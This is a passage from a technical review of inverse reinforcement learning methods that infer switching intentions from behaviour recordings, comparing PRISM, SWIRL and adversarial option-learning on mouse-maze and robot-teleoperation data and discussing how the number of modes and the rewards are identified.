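Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) present the most recent of these methods, PRISM, in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. PRISM replaces the switching rule with a small recurrent network that carries a summary of the recording from one step to the next. They designed it for switches that build up over time, and tested it on a simulated agent whose probability of giving up rose by 0.15 with each barrier it hit.

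PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood in this test, but it recovered values more accurately than a model with one reward for only one of the agent's two aims. For giving up, the error was 5.60 for PRISM and 6.74 for the one-reward model. For reaching the goal, it was 2.40 for PRISM and 2.06 for the one-reward model. These figures don't support Sheng and colleagues' statement that PRISM's rewards were the most accurate for both aims.

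On the mouse maze, PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. These correspond to typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for the mouse's actual move. But in this experiment PRISM's network uses the current action as well as the current state to assign an intention. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random. If one intention always turned left and the other always right, the network could use the turn to pick the matching intention every time. The log-likelihood would then be a perfect 0, although the correct value for a coin toss is −0.69. If the held-out score uses the network's assignments directly, as the model's equations suggest, it overstates how well PRISM predicts.

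The same leak would help explain why PRISM's score kept rising as Sheng and colleagues added intentions. On the maze, PRISM scored −0.87 with one intention, −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. Intentions can also collapse, as options can. When a transformer replaced the recurrent network, PRISM scored −0.87 on the maze with three intentions, the same as with one.

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, they recognised approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling, judging from the images without labels. With five or more, they found the segments too short to interpret.

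Someone who picks up a cup to put it on a shelf has the same goal while grasping and carrying it, so the intentions to grasp and to carry look more like options than goals. PRISM and Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues all give every state-action pair its own reward, which can describe either an option or a goal.

### The two families side by side

The studies support the following comparison:

| | Adversarial latent options | Reward-switching IRL |
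|---|---|---|
| What a mode is | A way of acting | Something the demonstrator wants |
| What training needs | A simulator in which the policy can act | Usually transition probabilities, known or estimated |
| Largest tests | Simulated humanoids and driving from camera images | About 2,000 states, made by grouping images |
| Number of modes | Usually set by the user | Set by the user, or inferred with a nonparametric prior |
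| Usual evidence | Return | Likelihood of recordings |
| After a path closes | The policy may need retraining | A planner can reuse the reward |

The two methods' environment requirements suit different problems. For a mouse in a maze, it is possible to list which nodes connect without simulating the mouse's muscles, and the recordings are enough to estimate the rest. A humanoid robot has too many possible states to list, but a simulator can supply as much experience as training needs. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues likewise justify using a discriminator in adversarial IRL on the grounds that the likelihood contains a normalising constant that is intractable when there are many states and actions.

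Including history makes the tables grow quickly. Sheng and colleagues point out that two locations in a 127-node maze already give 16,129 combinations. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models continuous movement but recovers rewards only in discrete settings, where it can compute the value function. One version of SWIRL uses IQ-Learn, as IDIL does, so it needs no transition table. In the small grid, its rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.74 and were noisier than the standard version's. Ke, Wu and colleagues did not test it on anything larger.

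Neither family has a reliable way to choose the number of modes. On the same maze recordings, SWIRL's developers found that three rewards fitted best, while PRISM's likelihood was still rising at six. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues defend choosing the number by hand because it lets researchers decide how fine a distinction they want. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues, 2022) presents a nonparametric method that infers the number of options, so such inference is not limited to reward-based methods.

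The advantage of a properly computed held-out likelihood over the return is that it heavily penalises a model for missing a mode, as the forward KL divergence does. Replacing the maximum in the Viterbi recursion with a sum would also give this likelihood for Option-GAIL. But it does not test what the modes mean, and it could not be used to choose between the two segmentations of Circle-World.

No published study appears to run both families on the same recordings and score them against known modes. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with clustering, and the SWIRL and PRISM papers compared theirs with other IRL methods and hidden Markov models. The closest test is Islam's study of students, described alongside InfoGAIL, but it offers little evidence about switching because even a method with a fixed reward outperformed the adversarial one.

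A fair comparison could use SWIRL's simulated grid, where researchers know the agent's true aim at every step and can easily build the simulator that Option-GAIL needs. They could measure each method's accuracy on the original grid, then add a wall and compare each method's predictions with what the simulated agent does.

### Rewards that the recordings cannot settle

Each reward in a switching model is separately subject to the ambiguity of IRL, but recordings from several environments can help. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that transfer to a new environment is possible without fully identifying the reward if the transition matrices of the recorded environments are linearly independent.

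Switching adds another ambiguity, since comparing the "home" and "water" rewards cannot show which one the mouse values more. The model plans as if the current reward would last forever, so adding 100 to the "home" reward in every state does not change the policy. How often the mouse chooses each aim appears only in the switching rule, which is not derived from a reward.

The planning model can also produce switches that the demonstrator never made. If the reward ignores history and makes each step at the water port worth 5 more than a step elsewhere, a near-optimal mouse leaves the port with a probability below 1%. Real mice leave soon after drinking because the port then stays empty for 90 seconds, so the model can fit almost every departure only as a change of aim. In the example that Ke, Wu and colleagues show, the versions of SWIRL with less history dependence switched rapidly many times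 and the full version did not, so at least some of those switches came from the model rather than the mice.

A missing state variable has the same effect in driving. Suppose a driver with a single aim holds the wheel to one side for three steps before the car visibly moves, and the state does not include the wheel's angle. A single reward that treats left and right equally gives each step a probability of 0.5, or 0.125 for all three. Two persistent rewards, one for each side, give all three steps a probability of about 0.5, so the likelihood is about four times higher with two rewards than with one.

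A sequence of aims can also be modelled as a single aim with several stages. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer "reward machines", which make the reward depend on what has already happened. For example, an agent rewarded for returning home only after drinking would drink and then go home, as would an agent whose reward switched from "water" to "home".

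The two explanations can still predict different routes. For example, one port might be four steps from the mouse and ten steps from home, while another is six steps from the mouse and two from home. A mouse that switches aims and at first considers only water goes to the nearer port and walks 14 steps in all, while a mouse with one plan for both stages goes to the farther port and walks 8. If the farther port lies in the direction of home, a switching model would probably label the second mouse's route "home", then "water", then "home" again, although the mouse never changed its plan.
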